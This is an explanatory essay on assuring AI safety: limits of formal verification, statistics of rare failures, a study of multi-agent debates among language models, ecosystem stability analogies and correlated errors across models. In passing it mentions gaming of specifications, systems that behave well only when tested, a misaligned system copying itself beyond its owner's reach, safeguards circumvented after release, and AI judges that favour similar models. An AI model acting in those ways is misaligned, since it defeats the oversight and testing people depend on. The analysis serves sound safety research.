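The software company Galois has a harder target. Its *High Voltage* proposes to verify the code that runs WireGuard, a widely used tool for private connections, in the Linux operating system, and aims to cut the work from person-years to days or weeks. Even if the project succeeds completely, its approach may not spread. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists organisations' reluctance to adopt verified code as a barrier, which may remain even if proofs take less work.

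These results are about code that people or models have written, which is much easier to reason about than a model itself. They don't show what a large language model will do, but verified code can still confine one. If the bank's software is proven to block unsigned payments, it protects the wholesaler from them no matter what the payments agent tries to do.

### A correct proof of the wrong thing

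The operator's proof about the battery relies on a world model that assumes the battery can always supply up to 30 MW, but batteries run down. On a cold evening, the network might order 25 MW for three hours, and the battery might be empty after two. The line would then overload, even though every step of the proof was correct.

Specifications can also have gaps. The property proved for zlib would hold for a "compressor" that left every file unchanged. Developers would notice that flaw, but an AI searching for the easiest way to satisfy a specification might find something equally useless and harder to notice. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a measure that usually tracks harm can stop tracking it once a capable system optimises for the measure, so specifications for strong planners need to be very accurate. They also say nobody knows how to write a specification for a chatbot that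 must never give harmful advice, because whether advice is harmful depends on so many facts about the person and the world.

Some of those facts may not exist yet. Großmann imagines an AI that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds. This work is harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction, and no world model written beforehand could include that pathogen.

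Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proven policy still meets its specification over *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. A controller that acts every five minutes takes 105,120 steps a year, so with ε at one in a million the guarantee is about 90% for the year. This figure is useful, but someone has to justify the value of ε, and the forgotten battery charge shows how a modeller could be wrongly confident.

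They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, the world must be predictable enough to model. This is partly right, but a proof of safety has to cover every path, not just the one that a dangerous plan needs. The AI's own model of the world may also be unreadable to people. Their third reply is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least means writing them down where others can challenge them. This is a good reason to prefer explicit models, though it doesn't show that an adequate one exists for an agent that reads email, writes software and negotiates with strangers.

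The approach is much more convincing for bounded tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues give examples that need little modelling: computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. An AI trying to cause a pandemic, or a person using one to do so, would probably need a laboratory. If no DNA synthesiser can make the dangerous sequences, nobody has to prove anything about the AI. But this protection depends on every manufacturer installing the safeguard, and it works only against dangers that somebody has thought to list.

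### How small a chance of failure is enough

Without a proof, a developer has to estimate the chance of failure from tests. If an agent fails each task independently with probability *p*, the chance that it completes *N* tasks without failing is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Even with a failure rate of one in a million, an agent will almost certainly fail at least once if it handles enough invoices. At 400 invoices an hour around the clock, the wholesaler's agent would handle ten million in just under three years. The expected number of failures is then ten, and the chance of at least one is about 99.995%.

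Even a failure rate below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure to establish with 95% confidence. In general, showing that the rate is below *p* takes about 3/*p* such trials, because a system that fails at rate *p* would pass that many only about 5% of the time. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a car which drives a million miles without a safety driver intervening "probably" fails less than once in a million miles. If "probably" means 95% confidence, a million miles is too few, because a car that fails once per million miles on average would still complete them without a failure about 37% of the time.

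If a single failure would be a disaster, the wholesaler might accept no more than a 5% chance of any failure in ten million payments. The agent could then fail in at most about one in 195 million payments. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 584 million tests without a failure, roughly 58 times the number of payments. A new version of the agent might need all of those tests again.

All of these figures assume that the tests resemble real use. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, so a good record from the early years may not last. A system that can tell when it is being tested could behave well only during tests. They also note that OpenAI's ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

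Engineers can sometimes avoid enormous tests by combining parts. If two checks each miss one bad payment in a thousand, and they fail independently, both will miss the same one only once in a million. About 3,000 trials of each check without a miss would support the one-in-a-thousand figure. But this method works only if the failures are independent, and confirming by direct test that joint failures are that rare would still take three million trials.

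The consequences of a given failure rate also depend on whether systems fail independently. Suppose 1,000 towns each have a battery whose controller makes one decision an hour, and each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of failing. Over 10,000 hours, or about 14 months, the controllers make ten million decisions, so the expected number of failures is ten whether or not they fail independently. If they do, there will be about ten failures, almost certainly in different places at different times, and neighbouring towns can send engineers. If they all share a flaw that makes them fail together, there is a 99% chance that none fail and a 1% chance that all 1,000 fail in the same hour.

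When people can repair failures, scattered ones are much better, and a rate of one in a million may be excellent. A bank that recovers ten mistaken payments has lost very little. When a failure would be irreversible, scattering doesn't help, because even one is too many. A misaligned system copying itself beyond its owner's reach could be such a failure. Copies of one model can also share a flaw, and then the formula for independent tasks no longer applies. A bounded guarantee therefore seems good enough for payments and batteries, provided that someone can stop the system and repair the damage, but not for a system whose first serious failure could be irreversible.

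### What tighter control costs

The easiest way to make the battery controller safe is to give it very little to do. The operator could keep the battery full in case of a cold evening and never use it to store cheap electricity.

*Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) argues that this loss is unavoidable for general-purpose agents. A robot waiter has to improvise, learn and make its own plans, because one that asked for approval at every step would be worse than useless. The same abilities would let it deceive or disobey people. Minai therefore proposes that people settle for behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone, as they do with other people and trained animals. That standard is realistic, but it needs a numerical limit on how often failures can occur, because one flawed model might be working in a million restaurants and so do far more damage than one careless human waiter.

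Too little control can also make AI less useful. Grid operators have not claimed the savings from flexible heat pumps and car batteries because nobody can guarantee that the agents coordinating them are safe. A safety proof would let people in such industries use more AI.

Controls on who may ask for what create a different problem, because they also block legitimate requests. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 99% of harmful requests while wrongly refusing 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it stops 99 harmful ones and refuses 9,999 legitimate ones. Security specialists are especially likely to be refused because their questions look like an attacker's, as happened to defenders during the attack on Hugging Face. A better filter would refuse fewer legitimate requests, but Großmann cites work by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, who found that filters did little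 better than chance against attacks that manipulate an agent's context. They argue that fixed rules must either let such attacks through or block legitimate requests.

This approach also gives power to whoever writes the specification. A proof shows that a system meets its specification, and a government could write one for censorship as precisely as an engineer could for a power line. Dalrymple and colleagues want collective deliberation to set the acceptable level of risk, and they rightly point out that outsiders can inspect and dispute a written specification more easily than a company's private training methods. Ammann considers the question of who decides unsolved, and the programme has funded work on how to combine the preferences of the people affected.

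Public rules are of limited use to people who can't access the system. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, depends on voluntary agreements with their mostly American developers. In September 2026 the institute said that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's model Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also recounts reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology can't assume it will always have access.

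## The King's College London proposal for a diverse AI ecosystem

A proof of safety leaves a lot of power with whoever writes the specification and decides who may use the system. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues would rather have no such central authority. In a paper that the journal PNAS Nexus accepted in December 2025 and published on 14 April 2026, they argue that, since perfect alignment is impossible, people should accept some misalignment and rely on agents with different aims to restrain one another. To test the idea, they had language models argue about ethics.

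### Influence in place of command

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues use the term *agentic neurodivergence* for deliberately giving agents different aims. Accidental variety, such as two copies of one model giving different answers by chance, doesn't count. They want one agent to seek the best overall outcome, another to follow rules whatever the outcome, a third to look for the truth and a fourth to explore new ideas. If an invoice looked doubtful, the wholesaler's outcome-seeking agent might pay it to keep a good supplier in business. The rule-following agent might refuse because a signature was missing, while the truth-seeking agent might ask the warehouse whether the goods had arrived.

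Each agent would share some but not all human values. If one became harmful, people would side with the agents closest to human interests and try to outweigh it.

No central program would direct the group. Engineers often use an *orchestrator*, a program that gives tasks to other agents and collects their work, but Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues object that an orchestrator is just another agent that nobody can fully control. They would rely instead on *influenceability*, how readily an agent changes its position when a person or another agent argues with it. A manager would give an agent reasons, directly or through another agent, instead of commands it is expected to obey, and might fail to persuade it.

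The proposal therefore depends on two conflicting properties. The agents must be different enough that they don't all go wrong together, but open enough to persuasion that the better ones can correct the worse ones. If persuasion works too well, the agents will all end up with the same view.

### The debates

The researchers put ten ethical questions to two groups of models, one proprietary and one open. The proprietary group included ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini, Grok-2, Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. Eleven models appear in the results for the open group: Qwen, Phi, Dolphin-Phi, OpenChat, Neural-Chat, StarCoder, CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder, WizardMath, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama. Several of these were built for programming or mathematics. *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues,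 lists a different set of 13 open models, including a 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek that doesn't appear in the results, so it is hard to know exactly which versions took part.

Agents could have one of four roles: putting people first, balancing ecology with the economy, maximising efficiency, or provoking the others. Those without a role received only a general prompt, which told them that they were discussing "a global existential issue" and could take radical or conventional approaches.

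The questions covered universal basic income, AI's responsibility for reducing inequality, genetic enhancement, global government, access to water and healthcare, factory farming, assisted dying, limits on free speech, and surveillance. The tenth asked for the most effective way to stop the exploitation of nature, "even if it requires radical changes to human civilisation". The researchers chose that wording to invite extreme answers.

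The agents took turns, and each had a memory of the last ten comments. A debate ended after 50 comments, after three repetitive turns in a row, or after 45 minutes. Provocateurs, which the researchers call *red agents*, stepped in 30%, 50% and 70% of the way through.

In the proprietary group, the provocateur was a human expert in AI ethics who questioned the value of human life, promoted extreme utilitarian views and expressed frustration with the models. The models could identify these comments as coming from a person. In the open group, two of the models were the provocateurs. Mistral-OpenOrca argued aggressively against putting people first, and TinyLlama proposed measures such as having AI govern the world to enforce ecological balance.

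The researchers analysed 1,029 comments, but the paper describes two groups of ten debates with at most 50 comments per debate, which allows only 1,000. Either some comments fell outside the limit or the paper's description of the debates is incomplete.

### Measuring a change of opinion

To detect when an agent changed its mind, the researchers created the *Opinion Stability Index*. A high score means that little has changed:

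index = 0.4 × stability of meaning + 0.3 × stability of complexity + 0.3 × stability of sentiment

To compare meaning, the researchers use a language model called RoBERTa to turn each comment into an *embedding*, a list of 1,024 numbers. Comments with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers then calculate 1 − cosine(*e*, *c*), where *e* is the new comment's embedding and *c* is a weighted average of the embeddings of the previous seven comments in the debate.

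The cosine of two lists usually measures their similarity, and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. With that meaning, the formula would be backwards, because a comment that matched the conversation perfectly would score zero for stability. The formula works only if "cosine" means *cosine distance*, which is 1 minus the similarity. The accompanying text calls it a distance, so this looks like careless notation rather than a mistake in the method.

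Suppose a comment has a similarity of 0.8 to the recent conversation, so its distance is 0.2. Its complexity has changed by 10% of the range, and its sentiment has fallen from 0.9 to 0.6. The index is then 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.80. Anyone who used the similarity instead of the distance would get 0.56 and might wrongly conclude that the agent had changed its mind.

A more serious problem is that the meaning score compares an agent with the conversation rather than with its own earlier arguments. An agent that holds its position while the others drift away will look unstable, and one that gives in to the group, which the proposal is supposed to prevent, will look stable.

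The complexity score is meant to measure how intricate an argument is by estimating the length of the shortest computer program that could produce the comment. The researchers convert the text into zeros and ones and divide it into blocks of four digits. Only 16 such blocks exist, and almost any paragraph contains nearly all of them, so the score mostly reflects the comment's length. An agent that wrote one sentence and then a full paragraph in support of the same view would seem less stable.

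A program called VADER scores sentiment from −1 to 1 using a dictionary of emotional words. Sentiment and complexity together make up 60% of the index, so the index would still be 0.6 if an agent's meaning score fell to zero and the other two stayed the same. The researchers count a change of opinion when the index falls below a threshold between 0.3 and 0.7, which they set separately for each topic. The index could therefore miss a complete reversal in some debates, and it might count an irritable restatement of an old view as a change.

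Other scores estimate whether a provocateur caused the change. One averages a score for how soon a comment followed the provocateur's and a score for how similar the two comments were, and attributes the change to the provocateur if the average is above 0.6. In a debate of 50 comments, the very next comment gets about 0.8 for timing, so it needs a similarity of just over 0.4. Two comments on the same topic could easily be that similar by chance. The researchers checked a sample of debates themselves but report no check by independent raters.

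### More variety among the open models

The proprietary models produced at most five clusters of opinion at a time, and the open models more than twelve. A *cluster* is a group of comments with similar embeddings. The chart stacks the counts for ten topics, so if these figures are its total height, twelve clusters would be only slightly more than one per topic, rather than twelve rival views on a single topic such as assisted dying.

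The open models also changed their opinions more often, according to the index. For each model and topic, the researchers counted one or two changes linked to the provocateur in the proprietary group, and as many as three to five in the open group. LLaMA was the easiest proprietary model to influence, and OpenChat the easiest open one. The researchers also measured the distance in meaning between consecutive comments, which mostly stayed below 0.4 for proprietary models but reached 1.0 for open ones. This measure doesn't depend on tone or length, so the difference between the groups probably isn't just due to the index's flaws.

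Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also claimed in their 2025 preprint that proprietary models were more sensitive to human intervention. The published paper, which should take precedence, finds that the human provocateur rarely caused major shifts.

Even if the difference between the groups is real, it may have little to do with whether a model is open. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues acknowledge that having two provocateurs instead of one probably explains some of the extra variety. The analysis also included the provocateurs' own comments, so two extreme speakers could add clusters without changing the other participants' positions. The open group also had more members, which created more opportunities for disagreement.

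The open group probably produced more comments too. The preprint's summed sentiment scores are 139.72 for the proprietary models and 486.62 for the open ones. No comment can score above 1, so the open group must have written at least 487 comments. Most comments in the proprietary group scored above 0.9, which suggests that group wrote far fewer. The paper reports the number of opinion changes rather than the rate, and a group that comments more often has more chances to change its opinion.

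Even the division between proprietary and open models is unclear. LLaMA and Mistral models count as proprietary in the results, but the supplement lists models from both families as open. A better experiment would give both groups the same provocateurs, the same number of participants and the same number of comments.

### Variety is not the same as safety

Even a better-designed version of the experiment would measure only how much the agents disagree, not whether disagreement prevents harm, which is the proposal's central claim. The paper describes a simulated environment with resources, shared tasks and the potential for conflict, but it reports only the results of debates. It doesn't report whether an agent gained control of anything or whether the others stopped it. The researchers treat the open models' greater variety as evidence of resilience without testing whether variety makes a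 system more resilient.

The study's risk scores, its closest measure of harm, provide little evidence that the open group was safer. ChatGPT sorted the comments by risk, even though it was also taking part in the debates. Proprietary models made riskier comments on some topics, but the open group had more comments in the "Harm-humans" and "Very-Risky" categories, mostly because of its provocateurs.

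Researchers could test this directly in the payments office by secretly instructing one agent to send money to a fraudster. They could then compare how much the company loses when the other agents have different aims, when they all have the same aim, and when a single well-guarded agent does all the work. They would also need to count the legitimate payments that each arrangement delays or blocks.

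Hector Zenil, the paper's senior author, told the psychology news site PsyPost that more diverse groups were "sometimes" less likely to settle too quickly on one dominant opinion, and that "consensus is not always the same thing as safety" (Dolan, 2026, *Fascinating new research suggests artificial neurodivergence could help*). He is right about consensus. If all the other agents agree to pay a forged invoice, one dissenter could save the company a lot of money, but only if it is right about the invoice and has some way to stop the payment.

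Zenil also describes the experiment as a simplified model and a "proof of principle", not a finished plan for governing AI. He rejects the idea that AI systems should be free to behave however they like. The published paper is also cautious in places, acknowledging that open models' variability creates a risk of misalignment and needs more governance. Its modest advice to organisations includes disclosing the constraints they place on their models and avoiding reliance on a single approach to alignment. This advice is sensible whether or not the experiment supports the larger proposal.

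### Influence works in both directions

The King's College London paper argues that the proprietary models' rigidity makes them harder to correct if they are already misaligned. This is plausible, since an agent that ignores bad arguments may ignore good ones too. But the experiment mainly tested whether provocateurs could push other models away from human-centred views. The paper doesn't report a trial in which other agents tried to talk a proprietary model out of a harmful aim it started with.

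Some of the open models moved towards the extreme agents. The preprint reports that Qwen and Dolphin-Phi agreed with these agents especially often. The published supplement adds that the two models changed their tone without fully adopting the extreme opinions. Hostile agents influenced them through the same openness that would let a friendly agent correct them.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues think AI is unlikely to develop its own intention to harm people, and that the main risk comes from people who misuse it. If so, making agents easier to influence could help those people. A fraudster can write to the payments agent as easily as a well-meaning colleague can. The agent needs to respond to good arguments and resist bad ones, and the Opinion Stability Index doesn't distinguish between them.

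Research with newer models suggests that this selectivity is hard to achieve. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, found that agents built on language models are typically much more sensitive than people to ordinary features of how a choice is presented. Some of these features led to better decisions and others to worse ones. The most advanced reasoning models were less affected, but at a substantial cost. The study concerned choices rather than ethical debates, so it doesn't directly test the King's College proposal, but it shows that an easily influenced agent isn't necessarily easy to improve.

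The models in the King's College experiment are also old. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues posted the first version of the paper in May 2025, and TinyLlama, with only 1.1 billion parameters, was small even then. The debates asked for short comments, whereas agents today may work for hours and act on real computer systems. Newer models might resist provocation better, or they might be better at persuading one another. The experiment can't show which, and it would be risky to assume that the gap between proprietary and open models has stayed the same.

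### What ecosystems can and can't teach

King's College London compares the proposal to natural ecosystems, in which diversity can support resilience. The science writer Matt Ridley made a stronger version of this argument in a 2026 speech. According to Rational Optimist Society's *Ridley*, he said that viruses and great white sharks threaten people but never take over, because other species limit them. He expects many "species" of AI to restrain one another in the same way.

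Some species in nature have also escaped their rivals. Brown tree snakes wiped out most of Guam's native forest birds after people accidentally brought the snakes there, and humans now dominate much of the planet. Even when an ecosystem survives, a particular species in it may not. A forest can recover from a fire without the bird that used to nest there. This matters because people considering an ecosystem of AI systems care most about what happens to humans.

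There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that diversity is enough. Many ecologists once thought that more complex communities were generally more stable. In *Will a Large Complex System Be Stable?*, Robert May (1972) tested this idea with a model of species that affect one another at random. He called a community stable if its populations return to their previous levels after a small disturbance.

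The model has *S* species. *C*, the *connectance*, is the proportion of possible links between species that actually exist. The strengths of those links vary randomly around zero, and *s* measures their typical size. Each species on its own would return to its normal population at a rate of 1. In a large community of this kind, the effects of the links almost certainly overwhelm that recovery unless

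*s* × √(*SC*) < 1

Squaring both sides and rearranging gives *S* < 1/(*s*²*C*). If *s* is 0.1 and half of the possible links exist, the community is stable only with fewer than 200 species. Doubling the strength of the links, so that *s* is 0.2, lowers the limit to 50.

The King's College proposal would have many agents that can readily influence one another. If how easily agents are influenced corresponds to *s*, then making them easier to persuade makes the group less stable in May's model, as does adding agents or connections between them. This argument tests the analogy with nature. It is not a finding about AI, because nobody has measured *s* for a group of AI agents, and their opinions may not behave like animal populations.

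Real ecosystems are not random, and later ecologists found several structures that help large ones remain stable. Allesina and Tang (2012), in *Stability Criteria for Complex Ecosystems*, showed that stability depends on who benefits from each link. When every link joins a predator to its prey, so that one species benefits at the other's expense, the limit in the first example rises from 200 species to about 1,500. The limit falls to about 75 when linked species either help each other or harm each other. An auditor who earns money by finding another company's mistakes is a little like a predator. Agents that flatter one another, or rivals that sabotage one another, are more like the pairs that make a community unstable.

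Weak links can also help by dampening the booms and crashes that strong links between predators and prey produce, as McCann, Hastings and Huxel (1998) found in *Weak Trophic Interactions and the Balance of Nature*. Stouffer and Bascompte (2011), in *Compartmentalization Increases Food-Web Persistence*, found that dividing a food web into compartments helps its species survive, because a disturbance in one compartment spreads less easily to the others. If AI ecosystems work similarly, designers should consider which agents can influence each other and keep some of them apart, rather than make every agent more open to influence.

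Today's ecosystems are also the ones that lasted. When a natural community is unstable, species may die out until the remaining ones can coexist. An AI ecosystem might stabilize in the same way, but people would have to live through the failures first.

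## Whether different systems fail independently

Suppose the wholesaler has five agents check every invoice. Each agent misses 1% of forgeries, and the wholesaler pays a forged invoice only if all five miss it. If the agents fail independently, the chance that all five miss a forgery is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. More generally, if *n* systems each fail independently with probability *p*, they all fail with probability *p*^*n*. The King's College claim that the danger falls exponentially with the number of agents relies on this kind of calculation.

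Now suppose that a tenth of each agent's misses have a cause that all five share, such as a style of forgery missing from their training data. About one forgery in a thousand will then get past all five, which is ten million times the previous figure. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when several systems fail at once for the same reason. It can happen even if the agents don't cooperate.

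Adding agents gives almost no protection against misses that have a shared cause. If a tenth of the misses were shared, two agents would let through about 1.08 forgeries in a thousand, and five would let through 1.00. The proportion of shared misses therefore matters much more than the number of agents, and researchers have been trying to measure it since the 1980s.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

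In *N-version programming*, several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. The programs run side by side, and the system acts on the majority answer. Programmers once hoped that keeping the teams apart would make the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

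Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million more tests and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from the corresponding output of a program they trusted.

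The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst passed more than 99% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 tests. They did so on 1,255, including two tests that eight programs failed. Programs from different campuses also failed together. One Virginia program failed 323 tests, and one Irvine program failed all of those tests too. If those two had failed independently, they would most likely have had no failures in common.

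The students made some of the same mistakes without copying each other. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically valid but can give wrong answers when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found appeared in two or more programs.

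Most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees, so professionals might have done better. But the group's most experienced real-time programmer wrote a program that shared several faults with the others. The experiment also covered only one fairly small program. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing the work. They had claimed only that the method may be less reliable than independence would imply, not that it was useless.

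### Why separate work produces the same mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how this can happen. Some inputs are harder than others. For each input, they define a difficulty, which is the proportion of all the programs people might write that would fail on it. If someone picks two programs at random, then

chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

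The first term is the value expected if the systems fail independently. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it cannot be negative.

Suppose 98% of forged invoices are crude, and every agent catches them. The other 2% are skilful, and half of all agents would miss any given one. The average miss rate is 1%, so if their failures were independent, two agents would both miss one forgery in 10,000. They actually both miss a quarter of the skilful forgeries, which is one in 200 of all forgeries. That is 50 times the rate under independence, even though the agents have never communicated. The difference between the two rates, 0.0049, is the variance of the miss rate across forgeries.

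Eckhardt and Lee proved that programs chosen this way fail independently only if every input that can come up is equally difficult. That is hard to imagine for invoices or most other work. The result is worse if someone chooses the inputs. A fraudster who sends only skilful forgeries will get one in four past two agents, and one in 32 past all five.

Voting can also increase errors on the hardest inputs. If 60% of agents would miss a forgery, a majority vote among three randomly chosen agents will miss it 64.8% of the time, because the agents that are wrong tend to outvote those that are right.

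The variance term comes from drawing both programs from the same pool. If two kinds of agent find different invoices hard, the extra term instead depends on how far their difficulties overlap, and it can be negative. In the example, if the second agent has trouble with a different 2% of forgeries, no forgery gets past both. Choosing systems with different weaknesses can therefore lead to fewer shared failures than independence would, while only keeping their makers apart may lead to many more.

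### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to 23 models, including versions of Claude, GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen, and had each write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the first 200 tests. In the million tests that followed, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if they failed independently.

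Failures overlapped strongly even between programs written in different languages and by different companies' agents. Ron and colleagues traced many of these shared failures to especially difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Every programmer, human or AI, reads the same specification, so an ambiguous sentence can mislead them all.

They also tried every team of three programs, with majority voting. A single program failed 387 tests on average, while a team of three failed 131, and more than two-thirds of the teams never failed. Cutting failures by two-thirds is useful, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that N versions once cost about N times as much as one, but language models have made writing them far cheaper. Given the expected 115 joint failures across all 48 programs, though, a typical team of three independent programs would have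 failed less than once in the million tests, so shared mistakes account for nearly all of the 131 failures.

### Language models and the same wrong answers

Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right. To find out whether models share weaknesses, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, pairs of models did so 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten possible answers per question, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

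Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. This suggests that AI systems won't automatically fail in more diverse ways as they improve.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Some of that gap may be legitimate, since good judges should agree about an unqualified applicant, but applicants still had far fewer than 20 independent chances.

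*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter measure of similarity. It refines an older score, which measures how far two models' agreement exceeds chance. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82%. If they actually match on 91%, halfway between 82% and 100%, the older score is 0.5. The refined score also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and includes how confident each model is.

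They then compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, and found that the more capable groups made more similar mistakes. They tested models as judges of other models' answers too. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the Llama model had scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. In the payments office, an auditor like this would be most lenient towards the agent most similar to it, whose mistakes it would also be most likely to miss.

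The evidence about open-ended writing is weaker. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 requests with many possible good answers to more than 70 models, and collected 50 responses to each request from each model. The average similarity between responses from different models was 0.71 to 0.82, on a scale where 1 means two texts have essentially the same meaning. Most responses to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river.

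Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this measure will rate any two answers to the same request as similar. Between 20% and 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas still scored above 0.8. The original pairs exceeded that level two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. In their own test of 15 newer models, 80.5% of the responses about time mentioned a river. Neither study collected human answers to the same requests, so it isn't clear how much more alike the models' answers are than people's. In any case, similar writing doesn't establish that models will make the same mistakes, such as missing the same forged invoice. The studies of wrong answers are better evidence about that.

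### What studies of newer models add

A shared error matters most when every available system makes it. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 models failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), so no method of choosing among their answers could have solved those problems.

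Chen's estimate based on how often pairs of models fail together was only 2.3%. But pairwise failure rates don't determine how often a larger group fails together. Suppose agents A and B each miss half of all forgeries, independently. If agent C misses a forgery only when exactly one of them does, no forgery gets past all three. If C misses a forgery only when both of them miss it or both catch it, a quarter get past all three. Any two of the agents fail independently in both cases, so anyone who relies on a large group needs to measure how often the whole group fails together.

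Seventeen failures are too few for a precise estimate, and a mistake in the answer key would look like a failure by every model. Chen also found that a varied group of models did better than repeated answers from one model of similar quality, though combining models rarely beat using the best one.

Voting did even worse in a test on Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but voting provided no way to identify which one.

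One measure of this overlap is the number of independent votes a panel is worth. If *n* models have an average error correlation of *r*, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always err together, a standard estimate is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.52 among five models, which makes them worth 5/(1 + 4 × 0.52), or about 1.6 votes. At that correlation, a thousand models would be worth less than two votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges from seven model families were worth between 2.0 and 2.5 votes.

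Some pairs are much more independent than this. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12 across 62 tasks, while a group of other leading models averaged 0.90. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when leading models from different providers judged which of two answers was better, their errors had a correlation of 0.42, no lower than the 0.40 among Gemini models. But between a leading model and an open-weight one, it was only 0.07. The leading models were more accurate on that test, so the wholesaler might have to accept a somewhat worse second auditor to get a more independent one.

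These results vary too much between tasks to give a single shared fraction for all AI systems. The wholesaler can't assume that two agents from different companies fail independently, but it can look for two that do.

### Shared causes and the cost of changing them

The instructions are often the easiest shared cause to change. If the wholesaler's written rules don't specify whether a supplier's new bank account needs a phone call, five agents may all guess wrongly, and an hour of rewriting could fix the omission. But Knight and Leveson had removed known ambiguities from their specification before the experiment, and the students' programs still failed together.

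Hardware and cloud services are another shared cause of failure. Many AI companies depend on chips from Nvidia and rent computers from a few large cloud providers. An outage at one provider could stop several companies' agents at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, in organisations that had little else in common. The wholesaler can protect itself by paying for a second agent on another cloud and practising switching to it. Changing the chips is much harder, because few companies can make advanced ones and developers would have to adapt their software.

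Failures of this kind usually make systems stop rather than approve the same forgery. If every agent stops, no payments go out. The danger is an outage that stops the auditors but leaves the paying agent running, so the bank's software should refuse payments whenever the auditors don't respond.

Many models share much of their training data because developers collect it from the same public internet. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four models on 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer on 172 of them. Shared training text is a plausible reason, though the count alone can't establish it. To reduce this overlap, a developer could leave out some of the shared data or buy records that its rivals lack, such as a bank's files on past fraud. Leaving out data could make the model worse in general, and buying records costs money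 and raises privacy questions.

Developers also train models on text that other models wrote, which can pass one model's mistakes to another. Jiang and colleagues mention this as one possible reason for the similarity they found, but companies disclose too little about their training for anyone to be sure. A developer could stop collecting rivals' outputs for training, but it would lose a cheap source of examples. Removing all AI-written text from public internet data would be far harder, because nobody can reliably identify it.

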